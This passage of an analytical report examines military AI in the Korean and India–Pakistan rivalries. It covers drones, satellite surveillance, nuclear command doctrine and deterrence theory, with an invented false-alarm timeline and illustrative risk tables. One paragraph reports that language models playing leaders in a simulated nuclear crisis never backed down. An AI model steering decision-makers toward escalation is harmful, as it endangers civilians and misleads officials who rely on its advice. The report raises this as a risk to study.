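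Outsiders can confirm only part of this. ABC News' *North Korea's Kim calls for rapid expansion of drone technology* (2026) reports that South Korea's military detected about ten short-range ballistic missiles on the day of the exhibition, so the missile tests were real. No independent journalists attended, but state media photographs show racks of small attack drones, a previously unseen tailless stealth drone, and a drone exploding against a vehicle. Some of the mock targets looked like South Korean howitzers and American tanks, so the drones are fairly obviously meant for use against South Korean and American forces.

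None of the photographs shows that AI steered a drone. A drone can hit a parked vehicle whether a pilot guides it by video, the crew enters the coordinates beforehand, or software recognises the vehicle. Wreckage containing recognition software, or a hit on a moving target while jammers blocked the drone's radio link, would be better evidence, but neither has become public. *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026), published by 38 North, the Stimson Center's website on North Korea, describes some of the military work as still at an early stage.

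The claim of AI guidance is still believable, because recognising a tank in the last seconds of flight takes only a small processor. North Korea also has some AI expertise. 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) traces the country's AI work to Eunbyul, a 1998 program that played the board game Go. The government founded an AI research institute in 2013, and some North Korean researchers have worked with foreign scholars, including in China, according to Interaksyon's *North Korea’s AI development raises concerns, report says*.

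### Smuggled chips and foreign chatbots

A United Nations resolution of December 2017 bans the sale of nearly all machinery and electronics to North Korea, including computers and their chips. An earlier resolution, 2321 of 2016, prohibits scientific and technical cooperation, as 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out. Enforcement has become harder since March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

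Nobody outside North Korea has published a reliable count of its advanced chips. As in Iran, the ban probably hinders frontier training much more than AI drones, because a smuggler could carry the processors for a hundred drones in a suitcase.

North Korean hackers and remote workers get around the shortage by using other countries' models. The workers take jobs at foreign companies under false names and send their wages home to the state. In January 2024, South Korea's intelligence service said that hackers had used generative AI to look for targets but apparently not yet to carry out attacks. By February 2026, 38 North was describing much wider use. Hackers were using AI to write malicious code and phishing messages, while remote workers used language models to write their CVs and altered their faces and voices in video interviews.

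38 North describes one worker who found an interview with an AI company through a recruiter in Florida. The worker copied the live subtitles of the interviewer's questions into a language model and replied with its answers. About 20 other companies offering AI jobs showed interest in the same worker that day. Such a job provides money, training and sometimes access to a company's code, which Pyongyang allows some workers to steal.

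The 38 North account of this interview relies on an investigator's unpublished notes, but AI companies have reported similar behaviour. In August 2025 Anthropic said that North Korean workers were using Claude to hold programming jobs and seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Companies can close these workers' accounts when they find them, but the workers could switch to open-weight models. North Korea therefore benefits from frontier AI advances that it has no realistic chance of making itself.

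### What Russia has given

Russia and North Korea signed a treaty on 19 June 2024. It commits them to cooperate on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. North Korea has since sent more than 16,000 personnel to help Russia against Ukraine, and South Korean intelligence believes the personnel have learned about drones, electronic warfare and combined operations.

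The evidence of Russian deliveries is strongest for conventional equipment. In May 2025 a group of eleven governments that had taken over sanctions monitoring reported that Russia had supplied North Korea with air-defence systems and jammers. The group also said Russia had shared data on how North Korean missiles performed in Ukraine, which helped improve their guidance. The next month Ukraine's military intelligence chief said Russia was helping North Korea make Shahed-type drones, but Ukraine has an interest in publicising such help.

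There is no public evidence that Russia has given North Korea AI software or advanced chips, and Russia has trouble getting enough chips itself. Combat footage might be more useful to North Korea. Russian drones have filmed many Western tanks, and North Korea could use the footage to train recognition software. It is not known whether Russia has shared this footage.

### South Korea's satellites, robots and drones

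South Korea has a practical reason to want military robots because its armed forces are shrinking. They fell by about a fifth in six years, to some 450,000 in 2025, largely because of low birth rates. In October 2026 the defence ministry opened a centre near Seoul to train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect dangerous chemicals. *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026) reports that the centre is the first of five planned AI hubs. The wider project includes target recognition for the air force and AI for command and control.

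The ministry reorganised its drone forces in June. Control of combat drones moved from a central command to the individual services, and all 500,000 or so service members are to learn to fly drones, according to Bahk (2026), in *Korea launches joint drone headquarters*. The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea planning to expand its drone capabilities against North Korea* reports that the military wants 110,000 drones by 2029. The old command had become controversial. In November 2025 prosecutors charged the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over drone flights to Pyongyang in 2024, alleging that he ordered them to provoke the North.

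Finding North Korea's mobile missile launchers is the hardest task, because crews can hide them in tunnels, forests and caves. South Korea launched five military satellites between December 2023 and November 2025. Four use radar, which works at night and through cloud, and together the five can photograph a site about every two hours. Software can search these pictures much faster than people can. Years ago, the United States ran a secret pilot project on using AI to look for North Korean missiles, according to a Reuters report quoted by Best Practice AI.

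Missile defence also depends on automation, though less clearly on modern AI. Computers combine radar readings, predict where a missile will land and assign an interceptor, much as Akashteer does with drones in India. They have to be quick, because a ballistic missile would take about 200 seconds to travel the roughly 195 kilometres from Pyongyang to Seoul. This estimate uses the formula √(2*R*/*g*) for an efficient path, where *R* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and ignores air resistance and the time the engine burns.

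The United States provides much of the rest. Its satellites detect missile launches by their heat, and it has sold South Korea Patriot interceptors, F-35 fighters and Global Hawk surveillance drones. It also limited the range of South Korean ballistic missiles under an agreement that ended in 2021. In 2023 the United States gave South Korea a larger role in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons. In a war, an American general would command most South Korean forces, although the two governments plan to transfer that authority to a South Korean general.

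### Two plans that depend on spotting an imminent attack

South Korea's strategy against nuclear attack is to strike North Korean missiles before launch, intercept those that get through, and retaliate against the North's leadership. Lee (2022) sets out a plan for the allies to follow if nuclear use appears imminent. They would announce a pre-emptive strike on the North's nuclear missile units with conventional precision weapons, and American nuclear forces would prepare to act.

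Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, proposes going further with an AI "kill web" that would connect satellites, drones and weapons, recognise mobile launchers automatically and cut the delay between detection and attack to nearly zero. This is one South Korean scholar's proposal, but it follows the direction of official policy.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law is partly a response to plans for strikes on its leadership. It states that if an attack endangers the command of the nuclear forces, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) interprets this as a warning that killing Kim would not prevent a nuclear response, and notes that the United States and South Korea have rehearsed strikes on the leadership. The law also permits nuclear use before an attack. According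 to CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, an imminent strike on the leadership, even a non-nuclear one, would be enough to permit it.

The automatic strike clause was already in the 2022 law, although Fox News presented it in May 2026 as part of a constitutional revision that March. Article 89 of the revised constitution instead says that Kim "may" delegate the authority to use nuclear weapons, which leaves the choice to him. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), the article very likely just publicises existing contingency plans for a war or an attack on the leadership.

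"Automatically" probably means that a senior official would have authority to order the strike if Kim were dead, not that a computer would launch the missiles. The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* relays this reading. There is no public evidence of AI in North Korea's nuclear command. But delegation is also dangerous, because an officer with poor information and a few minutes to act could mistake a broken communications link for an attack.

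The threat of automatic retaliation might make Korea safer if it convinced Seoul that attacking Kim was pointless. Han puts the North's arsenal at 60 to 100 nuclear weapons. If the North had 50 nuclear launchers and the South had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, two or three would survive on average, which ought to discourage a surprise attack. But a South Korean president who believed that a nuclear strike was coming anyway would have a reason to attack, because destroying 47 launchers could save millions of lives. Both countries' plans therefore give them a reason to strike first once they believe the other is about to attack.

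### A false alarm, minute by minute

The following timeline is an invented illustration, not a prediction. It is set during a tense week on the border, and its timings are rough guesses.

| Minute | South Korea and the United States | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A satellite photographs six vehicles leaving a tunnel. Software correctly labels them as launchers for a missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. | The missiles have conventional warheads, and the crews are on their way to a drill. |
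| 2 | A fusion program links the launchers to a burst of coded radio traffic and rates a nuclear launch as likely. | The radio traffic belongs to the drill. |
| 4 | Officers ask for another picture, but the next satellite is more than an hour away. American heat sensors detect nothing, since nobody has launched anything. | The drill continues. |
| 6 | South Korean missile crews and fighter pilots get orders to prepare a pre-emptive strike. | Radar operators see aircraft taking off. |
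| 9 | American and South Korean commanders discuss whether to wait. | Guards hurry Kim to a bunker, and his generals lose contact with him. |
| 11 | Software detects more launchers leaving their shelters. | The nuclear command has sent them out so that they would survive an attack. |
| 13 | The president must decide whether to strike before the launchers can fire. | A general who cannot reach Kim must decide whether an attack has begun. |

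The recognition software in this example correctly identifies real launchers, but no satellite picture can show which warhead is inside a missile. The error comes at minute 2, in a program's guess about intentions, and by minute 11 the South's preparations have produced evidence that seems to confirm that guess. Faster software would shorten the steps up to minute 6, but the next satellite would arrive no sooner, so the president would face the same decision earlier with no more information.

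AI could also help commanders recognise that the alarm is false. A program trained on years of North Korean exercises might show that these launchers were following the same route as in last autumn's drill. A drone already flying near the border might supply the second picture within minutes. The outcome depends largely on whether commanders use the time that software saves to check the warning or to fire sooner.

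Most such crises would probably end before minute 13. South Korea has watched hundreds of North Korean missile launches, including the ten in October, without attacking. American commanders would almost certainly urge delay. At minute 13 nobody has attacked North Korea's command, so the automatic clause would not apply if the general understood the situation correctly.

But the general may misunderstand it, and the law's separate provision for an imminent attack could easily be applied by mistake. A telephone call could settle the matter, but Pyongyang stopped answering the regular inter-Korean hotlines in April 2023 and renounced the 2018 military agreement with the South later that year. The risk on any given day is probably very small, but it would be much larger if the two armies were already shooting at each other.

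### Whom is South Korea competing with?

South Korea's spending on AI is too large to be mainly a response to the North. On 2 November 2026 President Lee Jae Myung told parliament that the government would spend 21.3 trillion won ($16 billion) on AI and chips in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*. That is nearly half of the North's 2024 national income, as estimated by South Korea's central bank. Lee promised a "smart, elite force" but justified the investment on the grounds of economic growth.

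South Korea's main competitors for economic growth are outside the Korean peninsula. Its two big chipmakers, Samsung and SK Hynix, compete with American, Taiwanese, Japanese and Chinese companies, and the government is also paying for South Korean language models and large purchases of Nvidia chips. Japan is a partner as well as a rival, and has shared live data on North Korean missile launches with South Korea and the United States since December 2023. China is a major customer for South Korean chips, but it protects North Korea and objects to some of the alliance's defences. Carnegie Endowment (2018) warned that measures to deter Pyongyang could create tension with Beijing and complicate relations with Tokyo.

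Military AI has more to do with the North, but the two Koreas are not simply copying each other. Kim's interest in drones owes a lot to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, according to Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University. The South is interested in robots largely because of its low birth rate. The clearest recent case of one Korea responding to the other involved missiles. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that South Korea's military described the North's hypersonic missile test on 3 October as a protest against the South's own hypersonic test.

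Washington would therefore find it easier to restrain South Korea's military AI than its frontier AI. Asking Seoul to train smaller models as part of a deal with Beijing would mean asking it to sacrifice economic growth, and no North Korean concession would make up for that. South Korea would also want the same limits on Chinese and Japanese companies. To restrain military AI, the United States could share satellite data on the condition that officers confirm any warning from a second source. It has restrained Seoul before. After North Korea shelled an island in 2010, American officials talked South Korea out of a retaliation plan that Robert Gates, then defence secretary, considered disproportionate.

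This influence may be shrinking. South Korea announced a record defence budget in September 2026 while President Trump was disparaging the alliance (Arthur, 2026, *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels*). An ally that doubts American protection has more reason to build its own satellites and missiles. The planned transfer of wartime command to Seoul would remove another American check on South Korea.

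North Korea has no patron that plays a similar role. China accounts for nearly all its recorded trade and could do more to stop chip smuggling, but Russia now offers an alternative. Neither country is known to have asked Kim to keep AI out of his weapons. Alliances would therefore restrain mainly the South. That could still help, because in the timeline above the North's nuclear launchers leave their shelters only after South Korea starts preparing to strike.

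## Limited war under nuclear weapons, and what AI changes

The imagined false alarm in Korea starts during a crisis. The stability–instability paradox implies that nuclear weapons may also affect how often such crises happen. In recent decades strategists have applied it to India and Pakistan more than to any other rivals. AI could change how often limited wars break out, how likely one is to turn nuclear, or both.

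### Snyder's paradox and Kapur's objection

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the stability–instability paradox in 1965. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) quotes his claim that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance". The nuclear balance is stable in this sense when neither side can destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike. Using nuclear weapons first would then be suicidal, and both sides know it. A state with the stronger army can therefore attack without much fear of a nuclear reply.

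Snyder was thinking of Europe. In 1954 the United States adopted a policy of answering Soviet aggression with massive nuclear retaliation. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* explains that this threat became less believable as the Soviet arsenal grew, because carrying it out would have brought a Soviet nuclear attack on the United States. American planners responded by making nuclear war more likely if the Soviet army invaded. They put troops and short-range nuclear weapons in its path and prepared limited nuclear strikes. No invasion came, either because these measures worked or because Moscow never wanted to invade.

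Robert Jervis, who developed the paradox further in 1984, came to doubt its conclusion. He argued that an attacker could never be sure the fighting would stay under control, so even a small chance of nuclear war might deter a large conventional attack.

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, objects that conditions in South Asia are the reverse of those in Cold War Europe. Western governments feared the Soviet Union because it had the stronger army and might want to change borders. Pakistan wants to change the border in Kashmir but has the weaker army. If both governments were confident that a war would stay conventional, India could answer a Pakistani incursion with a full-scale invasion, so Pakistan would have good reason to avoid provoking India.

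When Kapur was writing, India had about 1.17 million active troops to Pakistan's 550,000, and twice as many combat aircraft. Pakistan could match India near the border at first, because many Indian units were based far away. After about six weeks, India could have 28 divisions in place against Pakistan's 21, and it would probably win a long war. Pakistan's nuclear weapons offset this disadvantage only if India believes an invasion might provoke their use. According to Kapur, that risk lets Pakistan back insurgents or seize a strip of territory without facing India's full strength. The risk also attracts foreign mediators, whom Pakistan wants in the Kashmir dispute and India does not.

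Kapur's argument requires that a small clash be unlikely to turn nuclear straight away, or Pakistan would not dare to start one, and that a full-scale war be fairly likely to do so. Kurita explains how both can be true when each side could devastate the other. A state facing military collapse might use nuclear weapons even if it expected terrible retaliation, but it would be very unlikely to do so over a border post. Pakistan's nuclear threat therefore cannot prevent a proportionate Indian response, which gives Pakistan a reason to keep its provocations small.

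### The Kargil war of 1999

Early in 1999, less than a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control near Kargil. They occupied a strip of mountains 150 kilometres long and 8 to 12 kilometres deep, from which they could threaten Indian supply routes. The war began in May, after shepherds on the Indian side discovered the intruders, according to NPEC's *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation*. Pakistan claimed the intruders were independent militants, but they belonged to its Northern Light Infantry.

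India increased its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 and attacked the Pakistani positions, most of them above 4,500 metres. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting. Pakistan withdrew in July under a US-brokered arrangement.

India did not cross the Line of Control, although in 1965 it had responded to a Pakistani attack in Kashmir by widening the war. Kapur attributes this restraint at least partly to fear of a nuclear response. But V. P. Malik, India's army chief during the war, later told him that political leaders had mainly wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion cannot explain the restraint of a nationalist government facing an election, and attributes it to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence cannot settle the matter. Indian leaders may well have had both reasons.

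There is better evidence of what Pakistan's leaders were thinking. Jalil Jilani, a senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry, told Kapur that nuclear weapons had made Pakistan "more confident" towards India. Benazir Bhutto, who was prime minister when Pakistan began its extensive support for the Kashmir insurgency, said top army officers had been sure India "could not resort to conventional war" in response.

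Bailo and Goldsmith criticise Kapur's use of a similar statement by Bhutto in a later article. They point out that saying nuclear weapons deter India is different from saying they embolden Pakistan, and that Bhutto was out of office during the Kargil war. Her remarks in the 2005 article answer part of this criticism, because she connects the nuclear programme with the decision to support the insurgency. But she says only that it "may have led" to that decision, and she was recalling events from fifteen years earlier.

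Kargil fits Kapur's account better than Snyder's, since Pakistan, the weaker side, started the war. The war was a failure for Pakistan, which lost hundreds of soldiers and did not get the foreign support it had expected. Nuclear weapons may have made the operation look safe to the generals who planned it, but they did not help Pakistan keep the ground it had taken.

### The record beyond Kargil

After Kargil, Indian leaders began to suspect that Pakistan was bluffing. A senior Indian officer told Kapur that many policymakers believed Pakistan would not use nuclear weapons "until it is half gone". India sent soldiers across the Line of Control in 2016, bombed a site in Pakistan in 2019 and fired missiles at Pakistani air bases in 2025. In *Why Does Crisis Stability Remain a Wild Goose Chase in South Asia?*, the Pakistani researchers Mansoor and Ullah regard these attacks as part of an Indian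 effort to find ways to fight below the nuclear threshold.

India, the stronger side, has grown bolder since 2016 as it has come to think nuclear use unlikely, which is close to what Snyder would have expected. Kapur's argument is more useful for explaining Pakistan's behaviour in the 1990s. Both arguments leave much unexplained, since India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons.

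Statistical studies of many countries disagree about whether nuclear weapons encourage low-level conflict. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that they made all-out war less likely but encouraged risk-taking in smaller disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were neither more nor less belligerent than other pairs at low levels of conflict. They found more low-level conflict when only one of the two states had nuclear weapons, but a reanalysis of their data, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, found that this result was not robust.

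Bailo and Goldsmith complain that such studies can give a pair like Botswana and Costa Rica, which have nothing to fight about, as much weight as India and Pakistan. They instead compare India and Pakistan with a weighted average of other rivalries that had a similar level of conflict before 1990, which they treat as the year Pakistan became a nuclear power. Egypt and Israel make up 57 per cent of the average, Greece and Turkey 32 per cent, and two Latin American pairs the rest.

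After 1990, actual conflict rose well above the twin's level, as the paradox predicts. Bailo and Goldsmith found no such increase when they applied the same method to China and India and to North Korea and the United States. But their data end in 2010, only four years after North Korea's first nuclear test and a decade before the Galwan clash.

Even the result for India and Pakistan has another possible explanation. Kapur acknowledges that the insurgency in Kashmir began in the late 1980s partly because of rigged elections and other Indian misrule. It would probably have raised tensions after 1990 even without nuclear weapons. The paradox therefore plausibly explains particular decisions by India and Pakistan, but it is a poor general rule about nuclear rivals.

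### Two ways to apply the paradox to AI

The paradox can be extended to AI in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to ask how AI affects the limited wars that nuclear-armed rivals fight. The other is to compare AI itself to nuclear weapons, with a standoff between the United States and China over frontier AI in place of the nuclear balance, and wars between regional rivals in place of limited wars.

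India and Pakistan are already nuclear-armed rivals with military AI, so there is much more evidence about this kind of rivalry. In an APLN commentary, Sahar Khan describes four ways AI could make their clashes more dangerous, none of which requires a machine to control a nuclear weapon.

### Less time to decide

AI can process a warning within seconds, and officers may then feel they should respond just as quickly. India and Pakistan already have little time to respond because they are so close together. Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* notes that the United States is far from both Russia and China, while India and Pakistan are neighbours with a territorial dispute. Separately from AI, India is developing a hypersonic missile, BrahMos II, which Mansoor and Ullah expect to shorten warning times further.

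In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) illustrate the value of time with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 his computer indicated, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for a launch. He knew how the system worked and how it could fail. Nazir and Imtiaz argue that an official given a 94 per cent probability of attack by a deep learning model could not examine its reasoning in the same way.

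They also cite an experiment from early 2026 in which three language models played national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. None ever backed down under acute pressure. Newer models have since replaced these three, and Khan notes that neither India nor Pakistan has supported letting machines make nuclear decisions. The experiment is more relevant to a general who asks a language model for advice, since the advice might lean towards escalation without the general realising it.

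### Finding nuclear launchers

AI could make Pakistan's mobile missile launchers easier for India to find. As in Korea, a government that fears losing its nuclear weapons early in a war has a reason to use them first, or at least to move them out of their bases and give local commanders more authority.

The size of the threat depends on how good the tracking already is. Suppose Pakistan had 100 launchers and India had a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. India's chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). At 99 per cent per launcher, it would be about 37 per cent, so if tracking were already excellent, a small improvement could greatly increase India's chance of destroying them all. There is no public evidence that India is close to either per-launcher figure, but Pakistani planners may assume that it is.

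Mansoor and Ullah think India is tempted by counterforce, meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces. They point to Indian surveillance satellites, missiles with several warheads, and missile defences that could intercept the few Pakistani missiles left after a first strike. They also cite former Indian officials who have questioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Some of these capabilities are equally useful against China, so they don't prove that India plans to disarm Pakistan.

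Khan writes that better surveillance makes the stability–instability paradox "more pronounced". By Snyder's definition, it should weaken the paradox, because nuclear forces that are easier to destroy make the nuclear balance less stable, which should make both sides more cautious about small wars. In Kapur's account, some extra nuclear danger could encourage Pakistan to provoke India. But if India came to believe it could destroy every Pakistani launcher, Pakistan would lose the protection of its nuclear weapons. Very good tracking might therefore lead to fewer but more dangerous clashes.

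### Drones of doubtful origin

Investigators can often identify a drone's type from its wreckage, but not always who launched it, because several countries may own the same model and a government may pass drones to an armed group. AI could make identifying the launcher harder. A drone that navigates by recognising the ground beneath it needs no radio link, so there is no signal to trace to an operator.

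Khan notes that drones now cross the India–Pakistan border routinely and have made retaliation cheaper. She warns that one side could wrongly blame the other for an attack, and that automated air defences could then widen the fighting. This danger is greatest in peacetime. During the fighting in May 2025, Pakistan denied its first drone attack, but India did not believe it and struck back the next morning. If a single drone hit an Indian base during a quiet month, India would find it harder to decide whether to blame Pakistan's army, a militant group acting with the army's help, or militants acting alone. Drones would add to a problem India has faced for decades with attacks by gunmen.

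### Hacking near nuclear command

AI helps hackers find weaknesses in software and create convincing false signals. An attack could affect nuclear forces even if the hackers did not intend it to. For example, they might break into a military communications network to learn about troop movements, without knowing that it also carries orders to missile units.

The defenders might discover the intrusion but be unable to tell whether the hackers were reading messages or preparing to block them. A leader who feared losing contact with the nuclear forces could act while the network still worked. This danger is especially hard to assess because India and Pakistan keep secret how far their nuclear and conventional networks overlap. AI can also help defenders find and repair the same weaknesses.

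### Better information and weaker reassurance

Deterrence requires reassurance as well as threats, since an opponent that expects to be attacked whatever it does has no reason to hold back. The Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, a summary of a seminar paper about South Asia, argues that AI will make reassurance harder. It defines the dilemma as states getting better at detecting and deterring threats but worse at convincing rivals that their own actions are limited or defensive. AI reduces uncertainty about what a rival can do but increases uncertainty about why it acts.

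Suppose Pakistan moves a missile battery away from the border to show restraint. Indian software detects the move within an hour. The battery may be standing down or hiding before a launch. With poorer surveillance, India might have missed the move and so avoided the risk of misreading it.

The summary does not fully explain why AI would make intentions less clear rather than leave them as unclear as before. The most likely reason is that an army that sees more movements has more to interpret, and a suspicious analyst can find a threatening pattern even in harmless ones.

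Better information can also calm a crisis. Kapur estimates that India would need weeks to assemble its full advantage over Pakistan, and it could not easily hide hundreds of tanks on the move. If AI surveillance showed that India's armoured units were still in their barracks, Pakistan could be fairly sure that no invasion was coming, whatever Indian politicians said. The same surveillance would be much less reassuring about missiles and drones, which need little visible preparation. India and Pakistan attacked each other mainly with these weapons in 2025, so the pessimists' argument is stronger for the kind of clash that is now most likely.

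### Safer clashes, but more of them

AI could make each clash safer and still increase the overall risk of nuclear war. Suppose India and Pakistan have one clash a decade, with a 2 per cent chance that it turns nuclear, and AI halves that chance to 1 per cent by giving leaders better information. If leaders then come to see limited strikes as safe, and drones make those strikes less expensive, there could be three clashes a decade, which would raise the risk of nuclear war over the decade from 2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

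If *p* is the chance that one clash turns nuclear and *n* is the number of clashes in a decade, the chance that at least one turns nuclear is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Three clashes at 1 per cent each give a risk of 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for one clash at the earlier, higher risk. Two clashes at 1 per cent would leave the total almost unchanged, so if the number of clashes more than doubled, the increase would outweigh the benefit of making each one safer.

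Other assumptions give very different results. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Effect of AI | Clashes | Chance that each turns nuclear | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One a decade | 2% | 2% |
| Safer but more frequent clashes | Three a decade | 1% | About 3% |
| More dangerous and more frequent clashes | Three a decade | 3% | About 9% |
| More dangerous but rarer clashes | One every 20 years | 3% | About 1.5% |

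The last row shows what might happen if better tracking of launchers frightened both governments into avoiding small wars. A decade without fighting would then be poor evidence that AI had made clashes safer. The formula treats every clash as independent, but leaders learn from the last one. They may become more careful after a narrow escape, or bolder after an attack that had few consequences for them.

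There have been too few clashes between nuclear powers to estimate the chance that one turns nuclear. Kargil and the crises of 2016, 2019 and 2025 all ended without nuclear use, but even if the risk had been as high as one in three each time, the chance of all four ending that way would still have been about 20 per cent. Distinguishing a risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent would take hundreds of clashes.

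Researchers could learn more by studying the steps that lead to nuclear use. They would need to know how often warning systems raised false alarms, how long officers took to check them, and whether nuclear units moved or received new orders in 2019 and 2025. Both governments keep most of this information secret. War games could also help if researchers gave AI tools to randomly chosen teams of officers and compared their decisions with those of teams without the tools. Researchers would still largely have to guess how leaders would make the final decision to use a nuclear weapon.

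A rise in the number of clashes would not be enough to show that AI was responsible. India carried out three acknowledged attacks on Pakistani-held territory between 2016 and 2025, and two of them came before the heavy use of AI that its army reported in 2025. Bailo and Goldsmith's method would be hard to apply, because it requires similar rivals that have not adopted the technology, and most armed forces are adopting AI at about the same time. Records of why leaders chose to attack would be more useful, especially if they showed that a government had judged a strike safe because of an AI assessment.

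### Regional wars beneath a standoff over frontier AI

The other way to apply the paradox is to suppose that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) worked between the United States and China as its proponents hope. By Snyder's reasoning, if both countries were confident that the standoff was stable, they might worry less about wars between smaller states and do less to prevent them. By Kapur's reasoning, a fragile standoff could tempt a regional state to start a limited war, in the hope that the great powers would rush to settle it before it spread to their AI projects. But that fragility could also lead the great powers to restrain their clients more firmly.

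This comparison is much weaker than the one with military AI. Pakistan's nuclear weapons protect it because Pakistan could use them if India invaded. Pakistan has no control over American and Chinese threats to sabotage each other's training runs, so those threats would not make India hesitate. Losing an AI project would also be far less terrible than losing several cities, so the great powers might take risks over AI that they would never take with nuclear weapons.

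A standoff over frontier AI could still affect regional wars by influencing whether great powers help their regional partners. During a crisis, China might withhold missiles from Pakistan to avoid a wider confrontation with the United States, or it might supply them because it thought the standoff made one unlikely. This is untested because Washington and Beijing have not yet established such a standoff. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025 shows only that they can go to war without one. Better evidence would be a case in which a great power gave or refused help in a regional crisis and cited its AI standoff as the reason.

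## How regional crises draw in the great powers

A great power can be drawn into a regional war it would rather stay out of. A client in danger may frighten its patron into helping, or start a fight that the patron then joins. Catalytic escalation is the general term for a regional crisis that brings in a great power, whether or not anyone planned it. AI gives great powers new interests to protect in their clients' territory, such as data centres. A regional war could also set Washington and Beijing against each other while they are trying to agree on limits.

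### Narang's catalytic posture

The political scientist Vipin Narang groups the smaller nuclear powers by what they want their weapons to do. *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17* (McAllister, Coe and colleagues, 2015), a set of reviews of his main book, explains the categories. Some states threaten to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Others, like Pakistan today, threaten to use nuclear weapons first against an invading army. Still others have a catalytic posture, meaning they mainly want their weapons to bring a patron to their rescue.

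Suppose a nuclear-armed state with a great-power patron is losing a war. It moves missiles or assembles a warhead where the patron's intelligence services will notice. The patron concludes that someone may use a nuclear weapon unless it acts, so it sends arms or presses the enemy to stop. The signal is meant for the patron, so the enemy need not see it. A handful of weapons is enough, because the state does not expect to fight a nuclear war.

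Narang argues that the posture suits only a state with a reliable patron, and he counts Israel (1966–1990), Pakistan (1986–1991) and South Africa among such states. Andrew Coe, one of the reviewers, replies that Narang has no consistent measure of reliability. Narang himself writes that the chance of the United States rescuing South Africa may have been barely above zero. If a patron that unlikely to help counts as reliable, almost every nuclear state has one. Coe also concludes from Narang's case studies that the posture did not protect Israel from serious attack.

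### Israel in 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and within a day they had taken the east bank of the Suez Canal and much of the Golan Heights. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, Israeli leaders then armed their nuclear weapons and used the alert to pressure the United States into airlifting arms to Israel. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that many later writers repeated this story based on rumours or unnamed sources. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's fact sheet *Yom Kippur War* (2022) presents a version of it as established fact.

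The evidence that Israel prepared to use nuclear weapons in the 1973 war is thin. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan apparently asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused. The source is the Wilson Center's *Interview with Arnan "Sini" Azaryahu*, in which a political aide recalls what a minister at the meeting told him. The claim that Israel readied its nuclear weapons anyway depends mostly on William Quandt, who worked on the Middle East at the White House. He remembered intelligence that Israel had put its Jericho missiles on alert in the first days of the war, but he did not know what warheads they carried.

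For *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*, Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) spent almost a year searching American archives and interviewing participants. They judge that Israel probably took some steps to ready its nuclear forces, as a precaution rather than a message, and that American intelligence noticed. They found no significant effect on American decisions.

Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, doubts that there was an early alert. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, said he never heard of one, and no document confirms it. Raz thinks Quandt was remembering a later event. On 17 October, American satellites spotted Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, and Israel's chief of staff responded by deploying a Jericho missile battery without camouflage so that Soviet satellites would see it. The deployment was a signal, but Israel meant it for Cairo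 and Moscow.

Neither version supports the blackmail story, and Washington had a more ordinary reason for the airlift, since the Soviet Union was already flying arms to Egypt and Syria. Part of Narang's idea may still be right. Colby and colleagues point out that American officials already knew Israel might use nuclear weapons if it faced destruction, though they did not think the situation had become that serious. A client's weapons can influence its patron without any signal, but it is then almost impossible to show how much influence they had.

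### South Asia in 1990 and 2001–02

In the spring of 1990, as Pakistan stepped up covert support for militants in Kashmir, American officials feared that it was preparing to use nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to Islamabad and Delhi, and the tension eased. According to The Diplomat's *The Forgotten India-Pakistan Nuclear Crisis* (2015), Gates came away with the sense that Indian leaders had not perceived a nuclear threat.

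Delhi noticed nothing, which could mean that Pakistan had a catalytic posture and sent a signal that only Washington received. It could also mean that Pakistan sent no signal and American analysts misread what they saw. That October the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a reliable patron.

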